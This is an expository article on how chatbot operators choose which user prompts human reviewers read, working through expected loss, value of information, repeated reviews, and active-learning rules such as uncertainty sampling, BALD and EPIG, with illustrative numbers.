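# Active learning and Bayesian allocation of human reviewers in AI safety review

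## How prompts reach a human reviewer, and what a review is for

Companies that run chatbots and social platforms check what their users write for material that breaks the law or the company's own rules, such as threats, help with building weapons, or sexual content involving children. People cannot read everything users write, so a machine-learning model called a classifier examines it first, and human reviewers read a small part. Two fields offer methods for choosing that part. Active learning, a branch of machine learning, studies how to choose examples for people to label so that a model learns more from fewer labels. Bayesian decision theory, from statistics, provides a way to estimate the probability that a prompt (the text a user sends) is harmful, update that probability when new evidence such as a reviewer's opinion comes in, and choose the action with the lowest average loss.

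### One prompt from score to label

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how long a garden pesticide stays toxic in a closed room. The question could come from a worried parent or from a poisoner. The classifier gives the prompt a score of 2%, which is its estimated probability that the prompt is harmful. The operator has set a threshold, the score above which the system blocks a prompt that nobody reviews. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, describes a similar setup, in which a model estimates the probability that content violates a written policy and the operator compares that probability with a threshold tuned on validation examples to meet a target for accuracy or cost. The pesticide prompt then either gets an automatic decision or joins a queue for a person. If a reviewer reads it, the recorded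 verdict, called the label, can overturn the automatic decision. Engineers later add the label to the data on which they retrain the classifier, and the retrained classifier scores future questions about pesticides.

On ChatGPT, automated tools that detect a problem typically warn the user or block the reply, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how detection systems also flag conversations or accounts for trained reviewers, who read the flagged activity together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. Cases can also come from user reports. Reviewers may dismiss a case, pass it on for closer investigation or find an offence that leads to a ban, and OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others.

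Under Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring*, employees may also step in when automated review falls short of a confidence threshold, and they confirm or correct the machine's classification. These prompts can be quite different from flagged ones, because a prompt is flagged when it looks suspicious but falls below the threshold when its classification is uncertain.

One case followed most of this path and showed how uncertain a human verdict can be. About eight months before a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI's automated systems flagged conversations in which the person later suspected of the attack described gun violence. About a dozen employees read them, according to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Some thought the Canadian authorities should be told, while others doubted that the case met the company's standard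 for a report. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police until after the attack.

Some of the public counts cover only the last step in the process, when a company reports to an outside body. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American body that collects reports of child sexual abuse material, for January to June 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that the company gave no baseline for the number of referrals. Without a count of the conversations that staff reviewed, an outsider cannot work out what share of reviews led to a report or referral.

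### Scores, errors and expected loss

A false negative is a harmful prompt that the system lets through, and a false positive is a harmless one that it blocks. To weigh these errors against each other, an operator has to assign a loss to each. The calculations that follow use figures invented for illustration: a false negative has a loss of 100 units, a false positive has a loss of 1, and a reviewer recognises 90% of harmful prompts and 95% of harmless ones.

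An action's expected loss is the sum of the losses from its possible errors, each weighted by its probability. The pesticide question has a score of 2%, so letting it through has an expected loss of 0.02 × 100 = 2 units, and blocking it has an expected loss of 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 units. Blocking has the lower expected loss even though the prompt is almost certainly harmless. The two expected losses are equal when the score p satisfies 100p = 1 − p, which gives p = 1/101, or just under 1%. This is the best threshold when no reviewer is available. If both errors had the same loss, the threshold would be 50%.

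All of this treats the score as the true probability of harm, which is safe only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that its scores match observed frequencies. For example, about 2% of the prompts scored 2% should be harmful. Suppose instead that prompts scored 0.5% are harmful 3% of the time. The system lets them through at an apparent loss of 0.5 units each, but the true loss is 3 units, about three times the loss from blocking them.

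Classifiers built on language models can be poorly calibrated. Liu and colleagues found that when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, its scores bunch towards the two extremes, because the reasoning has often settled the answer before the model states it. To counter this, they sampled several lines of reasoning about the same content and averaged the resulting probabilities. Bunching is a problem when the threshold is near 1%, because the operator needs to tell a score of 0.5% from one of 2%. Good calibration is not enough, though, because a classifier that gave every prompt a score equal to the base rate (the share of all traffic that is harmful) would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell prompts apart.

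The base rate also affects how much of the reviewers' queue is harmful. Suppose 400 of a million prompts (0.04%) are harmful, and a classifier flags 90% of the harmful prompts and 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 360 harmful prompts and 9,996 harmless ones, so only about 3.5% of the queue is harmful. Blocking the whole queue still makes sense if each missed harmful prompt counts as a loss of 100 units and each wrongly blocked prompt as a loss of 1. The total loss is then 13,996 units, with 4,000 from the 40 missed prompts and 9,996 from the wrongly blocked ones, compared with 40,000 for letting everything through.

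### Deciding, teaching and measuring

A human review can be used to decide the case at hand, train the classifier, or measure how much harm gets through. OpenAI's transparency report for 2024 under the EU's Digital Services Act describes both deciding and measuring. A human moderator determines whether an image flagged by a classifier is illegal, and human raters periodically check the outputs of automated systems for accuracy. TikTok's account of its own system that year included training. Euronews (2024) reported that moderation there was automatic by default and that human moderators' feedback could help improve the machine-learning tools. A single label may serve all three purposes, but which prompt is most worth reviewing depends on the purpose.

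The pesticide question is a good one to review if the aim is to decide whether to answer it. The system gives it a 2% chance of being harmful, which is enough to block it without a review. Of 10,000 prompts with that score, 200 are harmful. Reviewers would pass 20 of these and 9,310 of the 9,800 harmless ones, assuming they err as often on these prompts as on any others. A prompt that a reviewer has called harmless therefore has about a 0.2% chance of being harmful. That is well under the threshold for blocking, so the system can release the prompt and the user gets an answer.

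Suppose the classifier gives a score of 50% to a prompt that mixes Tagalog and English slang, a combination rare in its training data. The system blocks the prompt, and an operator who applied the threshold strictly would keep it blocked even if a reviewer judged it harmless. Of 1,000 such prompts, reviewers would pass 50 of the 500 harmful ones and 475 of the 500 harmless ones, so a prompt they passed would still have a 9.5% chance of being harmful, more than nine times the threshold. The review may still be well worth doing because its label can improve the classifier. If many users write this way, a modest number of labels could correct the scores of a great many later prompts. Labeling a prompt that has the same score because its meaning is ambiguous, even to experts, would probably help much less.

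Measuring how much harm gets through requires reviewing some prompts that look pointless to review. Suppose a request for a soup recipe gets a harm probability of 0.01% and passes. A "harmful" verdict would raise that probability only to about 0.2%, because at such low rates nearly all "harmful" verdicts are reviewers' mistakes. The classifier would also learn little from one more recipe. But without reviews of such prompts, nobody can find out whether 0.01% is right. If the true rate is 0.1%, ten times as much harm is getting through as the scores suggest.

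People can find this out with a random audit, in which they review prompts drawn at random, with known probability, regardless of score. The soup recipe is useful as part of that sample. Prompts chosen for their scores cannot replace the sample, because the rate of harm among them cannot be used to estimate the rate in the rest of the traffic.

### Why reviewers are scarce and random reading finds little

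All these uses share one review budget, which is the number of reviews or minutes of reviewer time available in a period. This budget is hard to increase. Liu and colleagues describe the usual process. Policy staff label a few hundred examples to set the standard, then train expert reviewers, which typically takes a couple of months. The reviewers then produce a few hundred labels a week. Their labels often need several rounds of correction, and each round adds several weeks. Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand good ones usually takes several months and raises the cost of labelling at least tenfold.

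Social platforms employ far more people and still automate most decisions. TikTok had 3,738 human moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024, according to Drecksler (2026), in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*. With 189 million monthly users, that is about 50,000 users per moderator. In the same six months, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads, 94.1% of them through automated systems without human review. TikTok (2025) had reported around 27.8 million removals a year earlier, so the volume nearly quadrupled if the two reports count removals the same way. According to Social Media Today, TikTok also stated that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in the second half of 2025 were correct. That figure covers only content the system acted on, so it excludes false negatives.

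The staffing figures for ChatGPT are vaguer. OpenAI described the reviewers of conversations about harming others as "a small team" in a statement quoted in TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*.

Such a team would find very few harmful prompts by reading at random. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, first released in 2022 and published in 2023), which describes OpenAI's moderation classifier, reported self-harm in 0.04% of sampled user prompts and hateful content with threats in 0.017%. Finding one case of self-harm therefore takes an average of 1/0.0004 = 2,500 random reviews, and finding one hateful threat takes about 5,900. At an assumed 300 labels a week, 2,500 reviews take more than eight weeks and have a 37% chance of including no case of self-harm. The rates describe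 OpenAI's traffic before the release of ChatGPT and may be different now, but any harm this rare would take a similar number of random reviews to find.

Reviewers' own errors add to the problem. At the illustrative accuracy of 95% on harmless prompts, a reviewer who reads 2,500 random prompts will wrongly call about 125 of them harmful. If the reviewer also recognises the one harmful prompt, only a second look can distinguish it from those false alarms.

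The rarity of harmful prompts also makes simple checks on reviewers unreliable. Someone who labelled every prompt "no self-harm" would be right 99.96% of the time. Markov and colleagues noted that if they chose audit samples at random, annotators and auditors could agree arbitrarily often simply because so many samples were harmless. So they audited, in each category, 10 random samples that annotators had labelled undesired and 10 to which the model gave a probability above 50%. This kind of audit is good for finding annotators who misread the rules, but it cannot estimate how common harm is among low-scoring prompts.

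A better classifier lets reviewers find more abuse with the same budget. In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, in early testing with partners, it flagged 48% fewer images but detected the same number of abusive ones, so the entire reduction came from false positives. Reviewers now open 52 images where they would have opened 100, and each is almost twice as likely to be abusive (1/0.52 ≈ 1.9).

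### Active learning

Active learning is training in which an algorithm chooses the examples that people label. It can choose from a stored pool or from a live stream. With a pool, the algorithm scores a large batch of logged prompts and sends the most useful to reviewers. With a stream, prompts arrive one at a time and the algorithm must decide whether to send each one for review before seeing the next, so it needs a rule fixed in advance, such as a range of scores or a probability of selection. A pool suits collecting labels for the next round of training, which can wait a week. Any decision needed before the chatbot replies has to be made on the stream, while the user waits.

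Markov and colleagues drew a large random sample of production traffic, masked personal information and scored the sample with their latest model. They then selected prompts for labelling in three parallel ways. They chose some at random, which kept part of the data in line with real traffic. They chose others from samples that scored above a set level in some category, where undesired content was likely. They chose the rest by uncertainty sampling, which picks the examples the classifier is least sure about, in their case those with scores closest to 0.5. Annotators labelled the selected prompts, and the team retrained the model and repeated the cycle. They report that active learning captured up to 22 times as many undesired samples. Uncertainty sampling in this form would pick the slang prompt at 50% and pass over the pesticide question at 2%, even though the pesticide question is the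 one where a reviewer's verdict would change the outcome for the user.

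## The value of reviewing a single prompt

A reviewer's verdict on the pesticide question can change what the user receives, but a verdict on the slang prompt at 50% can't if the operator applies the threshold strictly. To quantify this difference, the operator has to calculate the value of a verdict before anyone reads the prompt.

### Defining the value of information

*Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961), a book about business decisions such as whether to accept a batch of purchased parts, defines the value of a piece of information as the utility a decision maker gains by changing course after learning it. Information that would not change the decision has zero value, however surprising it is.

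Nobody knows the verdict in advance, so its value has to be an average. For each possible verdict, the operator finds the best action and its expected loss, then weights these losses by the probabilities of the verdicts. The value of information is then:

expected loss of the best action now − average expected loss of the best action after the verdict

Raiffa and Schlaifer first calculated the value of information, then subtracted the cost of getting it and called the result the net gain. When a reviewer checks a prompt, the possible losses are harms let through and harmless uses blocked, and the value of information before subtracting the cost is the expected risk reduction.

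Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, developed the idea in "Information Value Theory", a 1966 paper that Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. He contrasted it with Claude Shannon's information theory, which measures information by probability alone. If losing everything on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper are equally probable, news of either carries the same amount of information in Shannon's sense. Howard argued that no measure based only on probabilities could show how much an uncertainty matters to a decision maker. The same objection applies to uncertainty sampling, which ranks prompts by how close their scores are to 50%, regardless of how serious an error would be.

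### A reviewer who never makes mistakes

Howard began with an imaginary clairvoyant who reveals the truth about an unknown quantity. No real source of information can be worth more than the clairvoyant, so the clairvoyant's value is an upper limit on what to pay for research. In his example, a company bids for a contract knowing neither its own costs, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1, nor the lowest rival bid, which could be from 0 to 2. If it bids optimally, its expected profit is 27/96. Learning its own costs would add 1/96, and learning the rival bid would add 27/96. The rival bid's range is only twice as wide, but knowing the bid is worth 27 times as much because it lets the company control whether it wins the contract.

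In prompt review, the clairvoyant is a reviewer who never makes mistakes. With the illustrative losses of 100 units for a missed harmful prompt and 1 for a wrongly blocked one, the better action for a prompt with score p has an expected loss of 100p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. An infallible review reduces that loss to zero, so its value is:

v(p) = min(100p, 1 − p)

v(p) rises steeply from zero to a peak at the blocking threshold of 1/101, or about 0.99%, and then falls slowly back to zero at p = 1. A review is worth 100/101, or about 0.99 units, at the peak, 0.98 for the pesticide question at 2%, and 0.5 for the slang prompt at 50%.

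Reviewing the slang prompt is worth less because the system already blocks it, and blocking is right half the time. A reviewer can only help in the other half of cases, by releasing the prompt, which saves 1 unit each time. In general, if missing a harmful prompt has a loss of L and wrongly blocking a harmless one has a loss of B, the threshold for blocking is a probability of harm of B/(B + L).

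A similar threshold applies in a case Raiffa and Schlaifer worked through, in which a buyer must accept or reject a lot of 500 brush spindles for floor polishers. Each defective spindle in an accepted lot costs 3.90 guilders, and checking a rejected lot costs 0.079 guilders per spindle. The buyer should reject the lot if more than 0.079/3.90, or about 2%, of the spindles are defective. This break-even point is the ratio of the two costs because the buyer pays to check good and bad spindles alike. The threshold for blocking a prompt is 1/101 rather than 1/100 because blocking causes a loss only if the prompt is harmless.

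Lykouris and Weng (2024) used the same quantity for posts on social platforms in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*. In their model, the loss without a review is the smaller of the expected losses from keeping and removing a post, and a human reviewer sees the true loss. If the possible losses follow normal distributions with equal variance, reviews help most on borderline posts, for which keeping and removing have nearly equal expected losses. With losses of 100 and 1, a borderline score is near 1%.

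Lykouris and Weng also warned that being borderline is a poor guide to which posts to review when possible losses vary much more for some kinds of post than for others. Suppose a mildly rude post has a 55% chance of breaking the rules, and wrongly keeping or removing it has a loss of 1. Keeping it has an expected loss of 0.55 and removing it 0.45, so it is almost exactly borderline. The pesticide question is much less borderline, with expected losses of 2 and 0.98. But an infallible review of the pesticide question is worth 0.98, more than twice the 0.45 for the rude post.

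The harm from a post builds up for as long as people can see it, so Lykouris and Weng multiplied the loss per period by the number of periods in which people view the post. If views are spread evenly, a review halfway through that time can prevent at most half of the harm. With a chatbot, much of the harm may be done once the answer is on the user's screen. A later review could still lead to a ban or a report to the police, but v(p) does not measure their value.

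### A reviewer who makes mistakes

In the running example, a reviewer recognises 90% of harmful prompts and 95% of harmless ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a prompt is harmful once the verdict is in:

- after a verdict of "harmful": 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.05(1 − p))
- after a verdict of "harmless": 0.1p / (0.1p + 0.95(1 − p))

Among 10,000 prompts that score 2%, like the pesticide question, the reviewer misses 20 harmful ones and wrongly calls 490 harmless ones harmful. The best response is to block a prompt after a "harmful" verdict, which raises the probability of harm to about 27%, and release it after a "harmless" verdict, which lowers the probability to the 0.2% already calculated.

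The 20 missed prompts then produce a loss of 2,000 units and the 490 wrongly blocked ones a loss of 490, for a total of 2,490 units over 10,000 prompts, or about 0.25 each. Without a review, the system would block every prompt at an average loss of 0.98, so the review is worth about 0.73 per prompt. All of this value comes from "harmless" verdicts, because a "harmful" verdict only confirms the block that the system would have made anyway. The fallible reviewer provides about three quarters of the value that an infallible one would.

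Among a million prompts that score 0.05%, only 500 are harmful. The reviewer catches 450 of them but wrongly calls 49,975 harmless prompts harmful. After a "harmful" verdict, the probability of harm is therefore only 450/50,425, or 0.89%, which is still below the threshold. The system should let the prompt through whatever the verdict, so a single review is worth nothing, whereas a review by an infallible reviewer would be worth 0.05.

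At 50%, too, the fallible reviewer is worth nothing for the decision, because a "harmless" verdict still leaves a 9.5% chance of harm. The value again peaks at the threshold, at about 0.84, and falls to zero some way out on each side, so only a limited range of scores justifies a review for the decision alone. *Free Information Acquisition* (2023), an economics paper, explains that, in general, a weak signal changes someone's choice only if they were almost indifferent between the options.

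The value of information cannot be negative if the operator is free to ignore the verdict. Raiffa and Schlaifer wrote that "one would never refuse to accept free information", but they also showed that a larger sample can make a buyer worse off if the buyer fixed the acceptance rule in advance and the rule does not suit the sample. A platform has the same problem if it treats every reviewer's verdict as final. On prompts that score 50%, the reviewer would release one harmful prompt in ten, so each review would raise the expected loss by about 4.5 units, from 0.5 to about 5.

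The result also depends on how accurately reviewers judge that kind of prompt. If they recognised fewer than about 53% of harmful pesticide questions, a "harmless" verdict could no longer justify releasing one, and the review would have no value. Reviewers could fall below this threshold even if their average accuracy, measured on easier material, were high.

### The argument for ranking prompts by value

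An operator who can calculate the value of each review has an obvious way to use a limited number of them, which is to start with the most valuable. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The scores are calibrated, and the reviewers' error rates are accurate.
2. The operator can state the loss from each kind of error as a number.
3. The losses from different prompts add up.
4. The value of a review does not depend on whether other reviews take place.

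If these premises hold and all reviews take equally long, reviewing the prompts with the highest values minimizes total expected loss, because swapping any of them for a prompt with a lower value would raise the loss. Each premise can fail, and the consequences differ.

#### Calibration

In the earlier example, prompts scored 0.5% are really harmful 3% of the time. Reviewing one would save about 2.65 units. Based on the score, however, a review appears to be worth only 0.40, well below the 0.73 for the pesticide question, so reviewers who followed the ranking would review the wrong prompts.

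Most of that saving does not require reviewing every such prompt. If a random audit revealed the true rate of 3%, the system could block them all and cut the loss from 3 units to 0.97. Reviewing each one would then save a further 0.62. So an operator who doubts the scores may do better to use some reviews to check them before trusting a ranking based on them.

#### Stating the losses

An operator who picks a blocking threshold also chooses how much worse it is to miss a harmful prompt than to block a harmless one, even though many people would hesitate to put an exact number on that ratio. A threshold of 5%, for example, implies a ratio of 19 to 1. Raiffa and Schlaifer complained that statisticians paid lip service to consequences while treating .05 and .95 with superstitious awe. They thought explicit numbers made decisions less arbitrary, since preferences usually rest on evidence that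 people can examine.

The ranking depends heavily on the choice of ratio. The table gives the value of one review by the fallible reviewer, with the loss from a wrongly blocked prompt fixed at 1 unit.

| Loss from a missed harmful prompt | Threshold | Score 0.05% | Score 2% | Score 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.425 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 0 | 0.131 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.99% | 0 | 0.731 | 0 |
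| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.400 | 0 | 0 |

When the two errors are equally bad, the slang prompt is the best one to review, and uncertainty sampling picks it. When allowing a harmful prompt is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, reviewing the pesticide question has no value. A "harmless" verdict would lower its probability of harm to about 0.2%, which is still above the 0.1% threshold for blocking, so the system would block it anyway.

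A review can lose its value when mistakes become more serious. *Making Information More Valuable* (2022), a theoretical economics paper, found that changing a decision problem makes information more valuable only if the decision maker becomes more responsive to information and the choice of action matters more. Raising the ratio to 1,000 to 1 makes the choice matter more, but neither verdict would then change the decision about the pesticide question.

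The operator can tell whether a particular prompt is worth reviewing without knowing the exact ratio. A review of the pesticide question has some value at any ratio between about 3 to 1 and 465 to 1, so people who disagree strongly about the harm could still agree to review it. They would find it harder to agree on whether to review it before some other prompt, and ranking the prompts requires deciding that.

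#### Adding up the losses

Raiffa and Schlaifer made a similar assumption when they subtracted the cost of sampling from its benefits. They explained that this assumption holds if everything that matters can be measured on a common scale and each further unit on that scale counts the same. The scale need not be money. They suggested it could be the number of patients cured, for example.

Prompts from the same person can break this rule. Suppose an attacker sends one dangerous request in five different wordings, and any one answer would be enough. A reviewer who stops four of them saves nothing, because the attacker still gets the answer from the fifth, but counting each prompt separately would give a saving of 400 units. Separate values can also be too low, as when someone splits a dangerous request into ten questions that each look innocent. The loss then comes from the set of answers, and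 no single prompt has a high value. In both cases it makes more sense to estimate the loss for the whole conversation or account, and to review at that level.

Adding up expected losses works better when users are unrelated and harms are ordinary. If thousands of people each have a small chance of receiving a bad answer, the total harm will usually be close to the sum of their expected losses.

### When one miss could be catastrophic

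Suppose that missing one kind of request, such as a request for help making a dangerous pathogen, causes a loss of 10 million units. The threshold then falls to about one in 10 million. The formula still works, but people could disagree about whether an operator should rely on it.

One argument for putting a finite number on a catastrophe is that an infinite loss leads to an absurd policy. The threshold would be zero, so the system would have to block every prompt with any chance of being harmful, and no fallible reviewer could ever release one. Howard made a related point about personal risk in a 1980 paper included in Howard and Matheson's collection. He imagined offering someone $1,000 to take a pill with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing instant death. A person may regard life as infinitely valuable in a moral sense and still accept a small risk to it for a price, or pay to remove one.

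Another argument for using expected loss is that it values harm consistently. Howard and Matheson summarise a paper on nuclear design which found that using the same monetary value of life throughout a design produces the highest level of safety. The same reasoning applies to allocating reviewers. If one team spends an hour preventing 1 unit of expected harm and another team could prevent 10 with that hour, moving the hour to the second team makes people safer overall.

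But Howard's method was for people deciding about their own lives. He held that only the person at risk, or an agent they have appointed, may ethically use it. The possible victims of a pathogen have not agreed to the risk and may never have used the chatbot. For risks that one person imposes on another, Howard proposed a ceiling based on society's experience. Courts could forbid anyone from exceeding it without showing insurance that would cover the damages.

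Expected loss also treats a certain loss of 10,000 units, such as 10,000 wrongly blocked prompts, as equal to a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 10 million. That is reasonable for gambles that recur often enough for good and bad luck to even out. But a catastrophe might happen only once, and the average does not help the people it harms. Howard's model of personal decisions allowed for risk aversion, which gives large losses more weight than an average does.

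A more damaging objection seems to be the practical one that nobody can check whether a score of one in 10 million is right. At 300 random reviews a week, reviewers would take about 640 years on average to find one harmful prompt. The expected loss is the product of a probability that nobody can measure and a loss that people can only guess, and a tenfold error in either would change the ranking.

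There is a good case for setting a separate limit for this kind of request and using expected loss to rank everything else. The operator could block or review every prompt in the category. The limit has to cover the total risk over a period, not just the risk of each prompt. If 10 million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, letting them all through means an average of ten misses. The operator still needs some estimate of the probabilities to apply the limit.

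### Why two reviews can be worth more than one plus one

The last premise was that the value of each review does not depend on which other reviews take place. This can fail because a label can help the classifier make better decisions later. It can also fail even if the only aim is to decide about a single prompt.

Two independent reviews can be valuable even when one is worth nothing, as with the prompt that has a 0.05% probability of harm. Of a million such prompts, both reviewers would call 405 of the 500 harmful ones harmful, along with about 2,499 of the 999,500 harmless ones. The probability of harm after two "harmful" verdicts is therefore about 14%, well above the threshold, so the system should block the prompt. Blocking these prompts prevents 40,500 units of harm, at a loss of about 2,499 units from wrongly blocked prompts. The net saving is about 38,000 units, or 0.038 for each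 of the million prompts.

An operator who looks only one step ahead would never find this saving, because the first review adds nothing on its own and so would not be carried out. The second review adds 0.038, and a third would add only about 0.003, bringing the total to about 0.041.

Raiffa and Schlaifer found the same pattern in factory inspection, where a sample too small to reverse the buyer's initial choice is worth nothing. In Howard's bidding example, two pieces of information are also worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Learning only the company's costs is worth 1/96 and learning only the rival bid is worth 27/96, but learning both is worth 29/96.

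Economists call this a nonconcavity in the value of information, because extra information does not always bring diminishing returns. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, traces the observation to a 1984 paper by Radner and Stiglitz, which assumed a finite number of possible states and signals. *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* later gave more general conditions under which the result holds. Whitmeyer showed that the pattern depends on how the amount of information is measured, and that one natural measure gives diminishing returns throughout. But an operator buys information in whole reviews, and measured that way, the second review of the 0.05% prompt is worth more than the first.

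Spreading reviews evenly can therefore be a mistake. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* found that someone choosing the best of many identical-looking options often does better to ignore some and study the rest more closely. With 100 reviews and 100 prompts at 0.05%, reading each prompt once saves nothing, while reading 50 of them twice saves about 1.9 units.

Requesting a second review only when the first verdict is "harmful", which happens about 5% of the time, takes even fewer reviews. The saving is still 0.038 per prompt, with an average of 1.05 reviews. After a "harmful" first verdict, the second review is worth about 0.75, slightly more than a first review of the pesticide question.

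These figures assume that the two reviewers make mistakes independently, but reviewers with the same training may misread the same prompts. Two reviews would be worth about 0.016 instead of 0.038 if the second reviewer repeated half of the first reviewer's false alarms, and nothing if the second reviewer always agreed with the first.

Looking only one step ahead loses nothing while there are enough prompts like the pesticide question to fill the reviewers' time, because the two-stage plan saves only about 0.036 units per review, roughly a twentieth of what a review of the pesticide question saves. If such prompts run out, the operator should compare whole plans, such as "read once, and again if the first verdict is harmful", because relying on single-review values would leave reviewers idle when they could still prevent harm.

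## The value of a label to the classifier

A reviewer's verdict also becomes training data and can change the classifier's scores for prompts that nobody will ever review. To count this benefit, an operator has to predict what the classifier would learn from a label before the label exists. The earliest rules use only the classifier's uncertainty about the candidate prompt. Later rules estimate how much the label would improve the model, its predictions, or the decisions that depend on those predictions.

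### Uncertainty sampling

Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, trained classifiers to sort news stories by subject. Random samples would contain few examples of a rare subject, so they trained a classifier on a few labelled stories, scored all the unlabelled ones, looked up labels for the handful with scores closest to 0.5, retrained, and repeated. This method, called uncertainty sampling, chooses the prompt x with the smallest |p(x) − 0.5|, where p(x) is the classifier's score for x.

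Entropy, Shannon's measure of uncertainty, gives the same ranking when there are only two possible labels:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It equals 1 bit at p = 0.5, about 0.14 bits at 2%, and zero when the answer is certain.

Lewis and Gale compared uncertainty sampling with relevance sampling, in which people label the texts most likely to belong to the category. A platform that reviews only its highest-scoring prompts is doing relevance sampling. This method finds rare cases, but they warned that it works less well as the classifier improves and tends to select near-duplicates. Uncertainty sampling can select duplicates too, so they took half of each batch from just above a predicted probability of 0.5 and half from just below. They also started with three known examples of the category, because finding a first example of a rare category by random sampling may take a long time.

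The rule picks prompts with scores near 0.5 even when one error is worse than the other. This made no difference in their experiment, where both errors counted equally. But in the running example, the blocking threshold is just under 1%, so labels on prompts near 0.5 refine the scores in a range where the system blocks everything anyway.

### Disagreement among several models

Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed query by committee in 1992. As Lewis and Gale describe it, the algorithm draws two classifiers at random from all those consistent with the labels so far, and a person labels a new example only if the two disagree on it. With a larger committee, a person labels the example on which the models' predictions are most evenly split.

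Freund and colleagues later proved that, under ideal conditions, the number of labels this method needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples examined, while the error falls almost as fast as if people had labelled every example. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts examined would then add only a fixed number of labels. But the proof assumes that some classifier could get every example right and that labels contain no mistakes, whereas the reviewer in the running example gets one harmless prompt in 20 wrong.

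An operator can build a committee by training each model on a different random resample of the labelled data, a method called bagging. In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) used the trees of a random forest as the committee in some experiments. In others, they ran one neural network 100 times, switching off a random part on each run.

Counting votes discards how confident each model is. If a model votes "harmful" whenever its score is above 0.5, scores of 0.49 and 0.51 produce the same split vote as scores of 0.05 and 0.95, even though the first two are nearly identical and uncertain while the second two are confident and opposed.

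### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Uncertainty sampling ranks two prompts equally if both have an average score of 0.5, even when the models agree on one and disagree on the other. For example, every model in the committee might give 0.5 to a question about lock picking that is so ambiguous in purpose that experts split evenly over it. The prompt in mixed Tagalog and English slang has the same average because half the models give it 0.05 and half give it 0.95.

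More labels would not make the lock-picking question any clearer, so its uncertainty is irreducible. The uncertainty about the slang prompt is largely reducible, because labels on similar prompts would show which half of the committee to trust. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, measured this reducible part with a rule called BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement:

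BALD(x) = H(average of the models' scores for x) − average of H(each model's score for x)

For the lock-picking question, both terms are 1 bit, so BALD is zero. For the slang prompt, the average score also has an entropy of 1 bit, but each model's score has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, so BALD is about 0.71 bits. The remaining 0.29 bits are irreducible because even the scores of the models that turn out to be right leave a 1 in 20 chance of the other label.

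In Bayesian terms, each model is a possible setting of the classifier's parameters, and the committee represents the probability of each setting given the labels so far. BALD measures how much a label on x is expected to reduce uncertainty about those parameters. Calculating that reduction directly would mean updating the model once for each possible label on each candidate, or 200,000 times for 100,000 prompts with two possible verdicts. Houlsby and colleagues showed that the formula above gives the same answer using only the current models' scores.

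They tested the rule on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy examples on the boundary between two classes. Selecting examples by plain entropy or by a committee's votes performed poorly there, because neither method distinguishes label noise from uncertainty that more labels would reduce. On datasets with little noise, plain entropy often did as well as BALD. The distinction should therefore matter more in prompt review than in sorting clear-cut examples, because the right label for many prompts depends on an intention that the text does not reveal.

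### Information about the predictions that matter

A classifier can learn a lot from a label about prompts that no one will send. Bickford Smith and colleagues gave an extreme example. A model learns a curve, but only the model's predictions between 0 and 1 matter, and someone measures the curve at M, 2M, 3M and so on up to M². As M grows, there are more measurements, and they lie further from that interval. The information they provide about the model's parameters grows without limit, while the information they provide about the curve between 0 and 1 shrinks to zero.

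Large collections of real data contain many such distant points. In a simulation with 100,000 unlabelled examples, BALD selected obscure cases at the edges of the data and did worse than choosing at random. Logged prompts also include obscure cases, such as messages in a cipher that one user invented. The models may disagree strongly about these messages, but labelling them would help the classifier with almost no other prompts.

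Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore proposed the expected predictive information gain, or EPIG. It measures how much a label on x would reduce uncertainty about the label of another prompt x*, drawn at random from the traffic the classifier will face:

EPIG(x) = average over x* and over possible labels y of [H(x*) − H(x* after learning that x has label y)]

H(x*) is the entropy of the average score for x*. If a correct label marks the slang prompt as harmful, the probability that a similar prompt is harmful rises from 50% to 90.5%, because the models that gave 0.95 become more probable. If the label is "harmless", it falls to 9.5%. Either way, the entropy for the similar prompt drops from 1 bit to 0.45, a gain of 0.55 bits. If such prompts make up 1% of traffic and the label gives no information about the rest, EPIG is about 0.0055 bits. If they make up one in a million prompts, EPIG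 is 10,000 times smaller. BALD is 0.71 bits in both cases.

To use EPIG, the operator has to specify which traffic matters. A sample of recent prompts is the obvious choice, but an operator about to launch in the Philippines could use a sample with more Tagalog. Bickford Smith and colleagues noted that nobody needs to label the target sample, which helps when privacy rules prevent people from reading it. Software could use prompts that reviewers aren't allowed to read as the target sample, and select other prompts for them to label.

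EPIG takes more computation than BALD. With 100 models and 1,000 target prompts, EPIG requires on the order of 100,000 calculations per candidate, compared with about 100 for BALD.

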